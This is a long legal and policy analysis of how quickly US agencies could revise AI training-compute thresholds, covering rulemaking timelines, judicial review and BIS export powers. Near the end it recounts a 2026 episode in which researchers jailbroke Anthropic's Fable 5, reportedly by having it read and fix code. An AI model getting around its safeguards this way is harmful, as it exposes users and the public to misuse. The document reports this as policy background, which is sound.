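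A training-compute threshold has the same problem, because a developer with 100,000 H100s could start and finish a run of 10^26 operations within a 60-day wait. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem only by ruling out a lower threshold.

Section 1211 made the President wait before any new notice level took effect, whether it was higher or lower. The President could add a country to the list of countries immediately, however, but had to wait 120 days after reporting to Congress before removing one. Applying the country-list rule to AI thresholds would let a regulator tighten them immediately and give Congress time to examine any plan to loosen them.

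## How long would an AI safety regulator take to change a threshold?

An AI safety regulator could probably change a compute threshold through notice and comment in about a year if it had its evidence ready and the White House agreed. If companies fought the change or officials disagreed about it, the process would more likely take two to three years. Because the regulator doesn't exist, these estimates come from adding up the steps of an ordinary rulemaking and checking the total against how long other agencies have taken.

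The public comment period usually lasts a month or two. Agencies spend more time preparing the proposal, getting it through White House review and responding to the comments.

### From evidence to a new number

Suppose the regulator wants only to lower its threshold from 10^26 operations to 3 × 10^25. It first needs evidence, because a court can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court held in 1983 that an agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for its choice. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that an AI agency would have to do considerable research before the formal process began. To justify the new threshold, the regulator would have to show which models fall between the old figure and the new one, what they can do, and why the line belongs at 3 × 10^25 rather than 5 × 10^25. The APA sets no time limit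 for this work.

The regulator also has to estimate costs. A 1993 executive order requires agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of any "significant" rule, and to do a fuller analysis of those with the largest economic effects. A separate law requires agencies to consider the effects on small businesses, which should be easy for a training threshold because small businesses cannot afford training runs large enough to reach it.

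The draft then goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a part of the White House budget office that reviews significant rules and gathers objections from other departments. OIRA reviews each rule before it is proposed and again before it is final, and each review can take up to 90 days. According to the Center for Effective Government's *White House Role in Rulemaking Could Improve, Report Says*, a review typically takes 60 days but may last 120 days or more. Agencies also spend time beforehand trying to avoid White House criticism.

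A new threshold would almost certainly count as significant, because the category includes rules that raise novel legal or policy issues. An independent regulator would also face the review, because President Trump extended it to independent agencies in February 2025.

OIRA review can also end a rule. In early 2026, BIS sent OIRA a draft that would have required US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). BIS submitted the draft on 26 February and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS did not have to take public comment on the rule, but the draft still ran into trouble inside the government.

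In a sample described in the Cato Institute's *Explaining Delays in Regulatory Publication*, agencies took just under 17 days on average to publish a proposal after OIRA cleared it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) averaged about 46 days.

The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, though Mark and Scher note that complex rules may need 180. Courts require the agency to answer only comments that matter to its decision, and it can answer similar ones together, so Mark and Scher overstate the burden when they write that it must respond to all of them. Replying still takes work, and is part of the reason the average final rule at the National Park Service grew from 849 words before 1976 to 4,014 afterwards.

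The final version goes back to OIRA. Once the agency publishes it, the rule normally takes effect after at least 30 days, or at least 60 if it is a major rule under the Congressional Review Act.

The Paperwork Reduction Act also requires an agency to get White House approval before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions. Mark and Scher say this can take up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268. Changing a threshold's number could avoid most of that time. When BIS proposed reporting rules for AI developers in 2024, it planned to use an approval it already had for industry surveys.

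The table adds up the time each step would take a well-prepared regulator and a slower one. The times for preparation and replies are rough guesses, and the others follow from the figures above.

| Step | Well prepared (days) | Slower (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence, cost analysis and drafting | 90 | 365 |
| White House review of the proposal | 60 | 90 |
| Publication | 17 | 17 |
| Public comment | 30 | 60 |
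| Replies and final draft | 60 | 180 |
| White House review of the final rule | 60 | 90 |
| Publication | 17 | 17 |
| Wait before the rule takes effect | 30 | 60 |
| **Total** | **364** | **879** |

The slower total is about two years and five months. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day wait would stretch the faster one to about 17 months.

### Four years, seven years or one

Published estimates of how long rulemaking takes seem to vary widely. In 2009, GAO examined 16 rules in detail and found that they took about four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly 14. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that standards the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, with a range from 15 months to 19 years. Of these 58 standards, 15 per cent took more than a decade, according to Littler's *Senate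 Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking*.

Many legal scholars argue that rulemaking has stalled because courts, Congress and the White House have placed so many demands on it since the 1970s. They call this ossification. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) examines the rules that the Interior Department proposed and finished between 1950 and 1990. Rulemaking did slow down. The department finished about 80 per cent of its earlier rules within 200 days of proposing them, but only about 40 per cent of those it proposed after 1975. Even in the later period, it finished 65 per cent within a year and about 90 per cent within two. Fewer than one per cent of the rules in the whole sample took five years.

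Yackee and Yackee's earlier study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), used data from 1983 to 2006 for the entire federal government and also found little sign of ossification. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) reports that their sample contained 14,495 rules and that agencies finished most of them well within two years. It also describes work by Anne Joseph O'Connell, who found average times under two years at nine of the ten agencies she examined closely.

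Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different starting points. GAO's 2009 study counted from when an agency began work on a rule, while the Yackees counted from the published proposal. In the table's slower case, the time to the final rule would be about two years and three months by GAO's method and just under a year by the Yackees' method. The Yackees acknowledge that their figures leave out the work agencies do before proposing a rule.

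This probably also helps explain an odd result in their 2010 paper, that extra procedures may speed rules up. An agency that expects a hard review has reason to do more of the work before the proposal, where their clock doesn't run. (They found that the effect might fade or reverse for proposals that had been pending for a long time.)

The studies also cover different kinds of rule. GAO drew its 16 cases from 139 major rules, whereas the Yackees counted every rule that went through notice and comment, many of them routine. The law professor Richard Pierce raised this objection in a reply to the Yackees. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, he argued that every study of economically significant rules has found strong evidence of ossification, and that the Yackees' data cannot refute this because they contain no useful information about such rules.

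The advocacy group Public Citizen found that those rules took about two and a half years on average from their first appearance in the government's regulatory agenda, and almost four at the EPA, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). When an agency asked for public ideas before writing a proposal, the average was 4.4 years, twice as long as without that step, according to Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*. The early request may not cause the delay, since agencies tend to make one when a problem is already difficult.

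Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* argues that slow rulemaking is a problem at particular agencies. It found that the median rule took 13 months across the government and just over a year at the office that runs Medicare. OSHA finished four rules in the period studied, and they took an average of a decade from proposal to completion.

More recent government figures give the number of rules but not how long they took. They do show how much the direction of a change now matters. Under a January 2025 order, agencies must find ten existing rules to repeal for each new one. According to the government's *Regulatory Reform Report*, agencies completed 646 deregulatory actions and only five significant regulatory ones in fiscal 2025. Raising a compute threshold would probably count as deregulatory because it would free some developers from duties, while lowering it would require the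 kind of regulatory action that agencies now rarely complete.

### Which of these rules is a threshold change like?

Some of OSHA's slowest rules did little more than change one number. Its health standards often centre on a limit for how much of a substance workers may breathe in. At the 2012 Senate hearing that Littler describes, one participant pointed out that OSHA had been working on its standard for silica, a dust that scars the lungs, since 1974. OSHA issued it in 2016.

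The experts and officials GAO interviewed blamed OSHA's delays on added procedures, shifting priorities and a demanding standard of court review. All three could also slow an AI regulator, but OSHA's job is unusually hard. It has to show that a limit addresses a significant risk and that each affected industry can meet it, and many thousands of employers may have to buy new equipment. An AI regulator that used its threshold only to decide which models to test would ask much less of far fewer companies.

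Medicare is a more hopeful comparison. Every year its officials propose new payment rates for hospitals and nursing homes, take comments and publish final rates in time for the next fiscal year. They do this even though a lot of money is at stake and hospitals complain. The officials know the date in advance, use much the same method each time and never have to decide whether a new rule is necessary.

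The same split appears within a single Interior Department agency. After 1973, the Fish and Wildlife Service finished nearly all its ordinary rules within a year of proposing them, but only slightly under 60 per cent of its rules under the Endangered Species Act. The Yackees suggest that complex science and political controversy may explain the difference.

A threshold change could be routine or contested. If the regulator raised the 10^26 threshold to keep pace with growing training runs, on a schedule and by a method it had used before, the task would resemble Medicare's, and a year seems realistic. Lowering the threshold to catch dangerous models trained with less compute would bring in developers who had never faced the rules, based on evidence that specialists dispute. That process would be more like an endangered species listing or, at worst, the silica rule. The first revision would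 probably be slow in either direction, because people would dispute the method as well as the number.

### Two compute rules that Commerce never finished

The Commerce Department has twice tried to write domestic rules about AI computing through public comment, and it has finished neither.

The first attempt that used a training threshold began in October 2023, when President Biden ordered Commerce to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations, as well as very large computing clusters. BIS took on the task, but its export powers do not cover domestic training runs, so it relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to ensure that industry can supply the country's defence.

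That law sets out its own procedure in the U.S. Code section *Public participation in rulemaking*. The section exempts rules from the APA's rulemaking provisions but requires a comment period of at least 30 days and written responses to the comments in the final rule. An official can skip prior comment for a temporary rule in "urgent and compelling circumstances", but must still allow 30 days for comment before making it final. The exemption therefore saves an agency very little time.

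BIS proposed its reporting requirements on 11 September 2024, more than ten months after the order. Every quarter, companies would have had to tell BIS about any training run above the threshold that they planned for the next six months, and then answer its questions within 30 days. BIS expected the requirements to apply to between zero and 15 companies, and estimated that compliance would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year.

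The proposal kept the President's threshold of 10^26 operations. BIS took ten months to prepare it even though the threshold had already been chosen, but it also had to work out the reporting system. BIS wrote the threshold into the regulation and said it would update the number as technology advanced. Each update would have required amending the rule, normally with another comment period.

Comments closed on 11 October, after the minimum 30 days. President Trump revoked Biden's order 101 days later, on 20 January 2025, but even the well-prepared regulator in the table needs 137 days to get from the end of comments to a published rule. The revocation effectively ended the proposal. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still lists the rule as a proposal, and the government's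 list of completed actions for fiscal 2025 includes neither a final version nor a withdrawal.

BIS got some of the information much sooner by sending a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified as likely developers on 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden's order. The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information without writing a rule first. A regulator with that power could quickly learn which models fall just below its threshold, but it would still need a rule to move the threshold.

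The other proposal took far longer to appear. On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office that term, President Trump ordered Commerce to write rules making American cloud providers check who their foreign customers are (Hayes, Tremaine and colleagues, 2021, *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)*). He was mainly concerned about hackers who rented American servers. He gave Commerce 180 days to propose the rules and required it to take public comment.

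Commerce asked for ideas in September 2021 but did not publish its proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), until 29 January 2024, three years after the executive order that called for it. By then, Commerce had added a proposed requirement that cloud providers report when foreign customers trained large AI models that could be used for cyberattacks.

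The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order itself, calling customer checks costly, burdensome for small businesses and ineffective against large-scale abuse. The order is now nearly six years old, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) still describes the rule as proposed and not enacted.

Commerce spent most of the time on both rules before it published any text for comment. The same was true of BIS's rule on remote access, which dealt with a closely related problem and took 37 months even though it needed no prior comment. But those restrictions took effect as soon as BIS published them. A proposal leaves the old rules in place, so opponents have more time to argue against it and a new president can leave it unfinished.

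### Skipping the proposal

Ordinary agencies don't always have to go through all of this. According to GAO's survey *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), which Mark and Scher cite, agencies issued about a third of their rules without proposing them first. Some of those rules were about internal matters or government benefits, which the APA treats separately. For many others, the agencies claimed good cause, the APA's general exception to prior comment.

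An agency that claims good cause to skip public comment has to state its reasons in the rule, and judges read the exception narrowly. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the federal appeals court in Washington wrote that judges should accept it "only reluctantly". The EPA had skipped comment so that a struggling engine maker could pay penalties and keep selling engines that broke a pollution limit. The court did not consider one company's troubles sufficient reason.

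The same court was more willing to let agencies skip public comment for security reasons. In 2003, aviation officials issued rules without comment that let them take away the certificates of pilots they considered a threat. The court accepted the lack of comment the following year, even though the officials had acted more than a year after the September 2001 attacks. Judges in the 1970s also let energy officials skip comment on some fuel-price measures because advance notice could have disrupted the market.

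During the COVID-19 pandemic, a district court blocked the federal mask mandate for public transport, partly because health officials had not properly justified skipping public comment. The case later became moot, but it shows that a judge may reject an agency's reasons for skipping comment even in a real emergency.

An AI regulator would have a decent claim to skip the comment period if tests showed that a model below the threshold could help someone build a biological weapon. It could also argue that announcing a lower threshold in advance would defeat the purpose, because the largest developers could finish a training run before the comment period ended.

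Good cause is least likely to work for routine updates, which are the changes a regulator would need most often. Algorithms are expected to improve, so a regulator that let its threshold go out of date for two years would struggle to persuade a judge that it had no time for comments.

Agencies also use direct final rules for changes they expect nobody to oppose. They publish the rule with a future effective date and withdraw it if anyone sends in a serious objection. This works well for correcting an address or repealing an obsolete form. If a regulator tried to change a compute threshold this way, a serious objection from a single AI company could force it to start again with an ordinary proposed rule.

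An interim final rule looks more promising, since BIS has used one for nearly every major change to its chip limits. But without BIS's exemption from the APA, a domestic regulator would need good cause or another exception to issue one. If a developer sued and the court rejected the regulator's reasons for using an interim final rule, the court could throw out the threshold.

### Is ordinary procedure too slow for AI?

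Mark and Scher want a government agency to approve advanced models before release, but they argue that its rules would fall behind because algorithms improve faster than agencies can make rules. Two White House reviews, a comment period and a paperwork approval could each take months, and the agency might have to repeat them whenever the technology changed. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt the agency from parts of the review, comment and paperwork procedures.

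Some of their figures describe the worst case. They use the maximum 90 days for each White House review and treat paperwork approval as a further obstacle after it, although an agency can do much of that work during the rulemaking. They also suggest that AI rules might be exempt from public comment as military or foreign affairs functions, but that exemption would be risky for a regulator of domestic companies to rely on.

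Their broader argument can be tested with the two cases from the first table. The comparison below shows how far a training threshold would drift while the regulator worked, with and without the steps that an exemption could remove, if algorithmic efficiency triples each year. An exempt agency would still have to gather evidence and publish the rule.

| | Ordinary procedure | No comment, White House review or wait |
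|---|---|---|
| Well prepared | 12 months, 3-fold drift | 3½ months, 1.4-fold drift |
| Slower | 29 months, 14-fold drift | 12½ months, 3.2-fold drift |

Mark and Scher are right that procedure takes a lot of time. It accounts for more than two thirds of the total for a regulator that already knows what it wants. But a slow regulator with every exemption would take at least as long as a well-prepared one with none. BIS's record fits the exempt column fairly well. It wrote its first chip limits into a general rule in eight weeks but took 12 months to deal with the A800.

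What the agency is updating also matters. Mark and Scher are mostly concerned with the detailed tests a model must pass before release, which may need rewriting whenever developers adopt a new architecture or someone finds a new danger. A year is a long time to wait for those changes. A compute threshold doesn't need a new rule for each new model, because it covers any later model trained with enough operations. It misses efficient models trained with fewer operations, though a threshold set low at the start would catch some of them.

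If efficiency tripled each year, a regulator that finished a revision every year could manage with ordinary procedure by leaving a threefold margin in the threshold, but it could not if efficiency rose tenfold each year. The slower case is bad at any of these rates, because the threshold would drift more than fivefold even if efficiency only doubled each year.

The easiest way to save time would be to do more work before the formal process begins. A regulator that continuously collected data on training runs, and kept its cost estimates and draft text up to date, could start from the first column of the table instead of the second. *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review*, a study of economically significant rules, found that agencies tended to finish sooner when they closely involved a wider range of staff in a rule. An AI regulator could apply this by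 putting its engineers, economists and lawyers to work on the next threshold as soon as it published the last one.

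## What can courts do to each kind of rule?

A court can throw out a domestic regulator's threshold because the agency explained it badly or ignored an important comment. BIS's chip limits are much harder to overturn, because ECRA excludes export controls from ordinary court review. Someone who sues BIS has to show that it violated the Constitution or a clear command from Congress.

### Suing a domestic regulator

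The APA lets anyone "adversely affected or aggrieved" by an agency's action ask a court to review it. The Constitution also requires that the person have a concrete injury that the court could remedy. A developer that must submit its models for testing because of a new threshold easily meets both conditions. A safety group that thinks the threshold is too high would find it harder to meet them, because a risk that everybody shares is usually not enough.

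Plaintiffs generally have six years to sue over a rule. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the Supreme Court held that this period starts when the rule first injures the plaintiff, so a truck stop that opened in 2018 could challenge a 2011 rule on debit-card fees. An AI company founded ten years after a threshold took effect could likewise challenge that threshold.

Courts can also make a slow agency act. The APA lets them order action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed". In 2002, nine years after Public Citizen and a union petitioned OSHA to tighten its limit on a cancer-causing form of chromium, a federal appeals court found that the agency had taken too long. OSHA issued the new limit in 2006. A statutory deadline, such as the FRONTIER Act's two-year reviews, would make such a suit easier to win, though the court would normally order only a decision and let the agency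 choose the number. Nobody can use the APA to sue BIS for delay, because ECRA excludes all APA review.

### How a judge tests the reasons

Courts mainly ask whether a rule is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court explained this test in 1983, after car-safety regulators scrapped a requirement for automatic seat belts or airbags. An agency fails the test if it relies on factors that Congress did not want considered, ignores an important part of the problem, gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to be a matter of expert judgment. The car-safety regulators lost because they never considered requiring airbags alone.

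The judge looks at the record, meaning the material the agency had when it decided. The agency's lawyers cannot supply better reasons afterwards. If the agency changes a rule, it has to acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but it doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must explain the change more fully if the change contradicts its earlier findings or upsets plans people made under the old rule.

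An agency must also answer comments that could affect its decision. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court voted five to four to put a pollution rule for 23 states on hold. The EPA had calculated its limits for all 23 together, and lower courts had since excused about half of the states. The majority thought the EPA had probably not explained why the same limits made sense for fewer states. The dissenters doubted that anyone had clearly raised the point in the comments.

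The agency may change its proposal in response to comments, but the final rule must be something the public could have expected. A regulator that proposed a lower training threshold and then adopted a limit on inference would probably need a new round of notice and comment.

### Who decides what the statute means?

For forty years, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice called Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress can still give an agency discretion, and judges then check that the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion and reasoned properly.

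The wording of the statute therefore largely determines who sets a compute threshold. If Congress tells the regulator to set the threshold at whatever level it judges necessary to cover dangerous models, the regulator chooses the number, but if the statute only says that the regulator oversees "frontier models", a judge decides what those are. The wording also affects who decides what counts as training compute. A regulator might want to include the operations used to train a teacher model before distillation, but a judge could read the statute differently. Lowering the threshold under the FRONTIER Act would clearly fail in court, because the Act allows only increases.

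The major questions doctrine also limits agencies. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authority from Congress for agency decisions of vast economic and political significance. A law that tells a new regulator to set and revise compute thresholds should provide clear enough authority for most changes. Lowering a threshold so far that it covered universities and ordinary software companies might still conflict with the doctrine.

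The doctrine is a bigger obstacle for an agency that claims the power under an older law. A June 2026 executive order set up voluntary government reviews of new models, and Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a mandatory version without a plausible basis in statute.

### A cut from 10^26 to 10^25

Suppose a regulator set its testing threshold at 10^26 operations two years ago and now cuts it to 10^25. Congress has let the regulator raise or lower the threshold. A developer that plans to train a model with 2 × 10^25 operations sues because it would now have to submit the model for testing.

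The regulator's main evidence is that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a developer can match an old 10^26 model after two years with a ninth of the compute, or about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, so the new threshold of 10^25 looks about right. But the developer pointed out in its comments that some estimates are as low as a doubling each year. In that case, the equivalent of the old threshold is 2.5 × 10^25, and the planned model would be exempt. If efficiency instead grows tenfold each year, the equivalent is 10^24, and even the new threshold is too high.

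Courts usually let an agency choose between credible scientific estimates if it explains the choice, so a judge would not try to work out which growth rate is correct. The regulator would probably win if it had admitted that specialists disagree and explained that it chose a middle estimate because missing a dangerous model is worse than testing a harmless one. Its case would be even stronger if it had tested models trained with 10^25 to 10^26 operations and found that some gave real help with biological weapons.

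The agency would probably lose in court if it treated the factor of 3 as settled and never mentioned the lower estimates. It could also lose for ignoring a serious alternative, such as 3 × 10^25.

The developer would probably also ask for a stay, an order that puts the rule on hold during the case. The judge would consider how likely the developer is to win, whether it would suffer harm that a later victory could not repair, and how a stay would affect other people and the public. If the developer wins the case, the usual remedy is vacatur, which cancels the rule for everyone. But if the agency's mistake looks easy to fix and cancelling the rule would be disruptive, the judge can send the rule back and leave it in force meanwhile.

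| What the court does | Threshold that applies |
|---|---|
| Refuses a stay and upholds the rule | 10^25 throughout |
| Grants a stay and later upholds the rule | 10^26 during the case, then 10^25 |
| Vacates the rule | 10^26 until the regulator finishes a new rule |
| Sends the rule back without vacating it | 10^25 while the regulator improves its explanation |

The worst result for the regulator is that a court stays the new rule and later vacates it. If the case takes 18 months and a replacement rule takes another year, the old threshold remains in force for two and a half years after the regulator tried to change it. If efficiency tripled each year, it would improve about 16-fold in that time.

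### The cost of expecting a lawsuit

The threat of a lawsuit slows rulemaking even if nobody sues. Staff who expect a judge to read the record will commission another study, analyse another alternative and answer comments they could probably have ignored. A slow regulator might spend 545 of its 879 days on evidence, drafting and replies. Nobody can say how much of that time is spent satisfying a judge, and some of the work improves the rule.

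OSHA's experience shows why agencies are so careful. In June 1988, it proposed to update its exposure limits for hundreds of substances at once, and finished the rule, which set limits for 428, just over seven months later. In 1992, a federal appeals court threw out all the new limits because OSHA had not shown, for each substance, that the limit addressed a significant risk and that industry could meet it. OSHA went back to limits that mostly dated from 1971, and many of those still apply.

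An AI regulator might face a less strict standard, because much of the one applied to OSHA came from OSHA's own statute. It would also have far fewer numbers to defend. But the case shows that a court can strike down a fast update, leaving the agency with older numbers than a slower update would have produced.

Agencies can also respond to court defeats by writing fewer rules. The law professors Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that the federal car-safety agency did this. After losing in court over its standards, it turned to recalls of defective cars, which judges were more willing to uphold.

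### What is left of review for BIS

ECRA takes away the APA's right to sue, but a company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution. It can also ask for ultra vires review, in which a court decides only whether an agency plainly exceeded the authority Congress gave it.

Changji Esquel, a company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang, made the second argument. In July 2020, Commerce put it and ten other Chinese companies on the Entity List over human-rights abuses, and accused it of using forced labour. The company argued that ECRA's instruction to keep the list refers to threats such as weapons and terrorism, and does not mention human rights.

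The federal appeals court in Washington rejected that argument two years later. Judge Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, set out three conditions for winning an ultra vires claim:

- any bar on review in the statute is implied, not express;
- the plaintiff has no other way to get the claim reviewed;
- the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory".

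The court decided the case on the third condition, because nothing in ECRA clearly prohibited the listing. The law also lets Commerce take any other action necessary to carry it out, and protecting human rights is one of its stated purposes. Katsas added that judges owe the government extra deference on foreign affairs and national security, and he compared the claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football.

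The company also argued that BIS had broken its own regulation, which requires "specific and articulable facts" for a listing. The court doubted that ultra vires review covers an agency's breach of its own rules. Even if it does, the court would not examine BIS's evidence or explanation, because that would restore the kind of review Congress had ruled out. It relied heavily on another D.C. Circuit decision from eleven days earlier, *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022).

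The table compares a company's chances against each agency.

| The company's complaint | Against a domestic regulator | Against BIS |
|---|---|---|
| It ignored an important comment | Can win | Cannot get review |
| Its evidence does not support the number | Can win | Cannot get review |
| It misread the statute | The judge decides independently | Wins only if the error is obvious and extreme |
| It broke its own regulation | Can win | Probably cannot get review |
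| It violated the Constitution | Can win | Can win |

*Loper Bright* probably widened the gap in how courts treat the two agencies' rules. The Court based that decision on section 706 of the APA, and ECRA exempts BIS's export controls from that section. Courts no longer defer to a domestic regulator's reading of an unclear statute, but BIS seems to have kept that deference.

If BIS halved its 4,800 TPP limit to 2,400, a chipmaker could not argue in court that 3,600 would have been more sensible. A court has probably never set aside one of BIS's chip limits, and there is no well-known case of it. Chipmakers also have a practical reason not to sue BIS, since they will need its licences again.

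Constitutional claims are more likely to succeed when BIS controls information. In 1999, an appeals court panel held that limits on exporting encryption source code violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew the decision to rehear the case, and the government soon loosened the rules. Companies would find it much harder to make a free-speech argument about chip sales.

The litigation over files for 3D-printed guns shows that the bar on review also protects decisions to loosen controls. In 2018, the State Department agreed to let a company publish such files online. Several states sued, and in 2019 a judge threw out the decision, partly because the department had not explained its reversal. The government then moved the files from State's control to Commerce's, and the states won another order blocking the move. In 2021, a federal appeals court lifted that order because Congress had barred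 APA review of both departments' decisions. Anyone who sued BIS for easing its limits on chips for China in January 2026 would face the same obstacle.

### The letter to Anthropic

In June 2026, Commerce used its export powers on a finished AI model. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards against hacking. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around the safeguards (a jailbreak). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials and Treasury Secretary Bessent about it on 11 June.

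Officials contacted Anthropic at about 1 p.m. the next day and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to an Axios report cited in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026). A letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by 10 p.m. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the letter, but the press accounts put the deadline before the letter.

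The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. The company could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off everyone.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

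David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, according to Rozenshtein. A senior official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* called export controls "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate. Another senior official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences.

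Under the APA, a judge would have asked for the government's evidence on this point. BIS also had to convince few people within the government. At a House hearing in July, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reports. Licence applications go to State, Defense and Energy, but "is informed" letters do not require their approval. Kessler denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said the government had assessed the risks itself. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the AI testing centre elsewhere in Commerce.

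Commerce backed down in stages, first letting a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 on 26 June, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June, after 18 days, it withdrew the licence requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

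### Is using a model remotely an export?

The letter cited two legal grounds. The first was ECRA's power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, which is meant for technologies that several departments have already identified. The second was section 744.22 of BIS's regulations, which covers exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second ground odd, since the letter covered foreign nationals from every country and did not specify which military-intelligence uses it was meant to prevent.

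Both grounds apply only if there is an export, which for a foreign national inside the United States means a "release" of technology or source code. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. BIS said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, and its older opinions on cloud software supported the same conclusion.

The government's best reply is probably that access gives away some of the technology if a foreign company can train its own model on Fable's answers, a process called distillation. But Harvard Law Review points out that, in a similar case, BIS does not count giving a foreign national a compiled program as a release, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

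Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might itself be controlled technology, which the user clearly receives. This argument could justify limiting dangerous answers, but Mayer Brown notes that the letter never identified which controlled items the models could help produce.

### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic chose to negotiate, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, which makes litigation software and has staff in Canada, filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in federal court in Washington on 23 June, asking the court to cancel the directive and block its enforcement. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the directive went beyond ECRA.

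The court never ruled on this because Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He may be right, but Legion could still have lost. Perhaps the letter's most obvious flaw was that it imposed a worldwide ban under a regulation about a few countries, but that is a breach of BIS's own rules, and the *Changji Esquel* court doubted that it could review such breaches. Shutzer's point about evidence would not have helped much either. The argument that remote use is not an export at all was better for Legion, because it concerns the limits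 of ECRA itself. However, ECRA does not define "release", which would have made it hard to show that BIS broke a clear prohibition.

Legion could also have brought a free-speech claim, which does not depend on ECRA. It argued in its complaint that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some emergency trade restrictions. But that protection is in the emergency-powers law, and ECRA has no equivalent.

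Anthropic's decision not to sue may have been sensible. HSF Kramer (2026) suggests that cooperation can bring faster results than litigation, and 18 days is less time than most courts need to decide a case. But at that speed, BIS can also impose a control, obtain promises from a company and withdraw the control before any judge has ruled on it.

### Is such light review a good idea?

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) describes the argument from defenders of light judicial review that if a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical questions later. A stay could also defeat the purpose of a chip limit, since buyers could stock up while the limit was on hold.

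The other common argument is that BIS may rely on intelligence it cannot show to the company it is restricting. But a rule reported by Visual Compliance (2020) already lets BIS give classified information to a judge privately, so the judge could check the evidence without revealing it to the company. At present, though, ultra vires review gives the judge little reason to look at it.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision behind the June letter arbitrary because it rested on no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for danger. Anthropic was already fighting the government over military use of its models, so outsiders could not tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to punish the company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not explain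 why it had singled out Anthropic. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected more generally that major policies now reach companies through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

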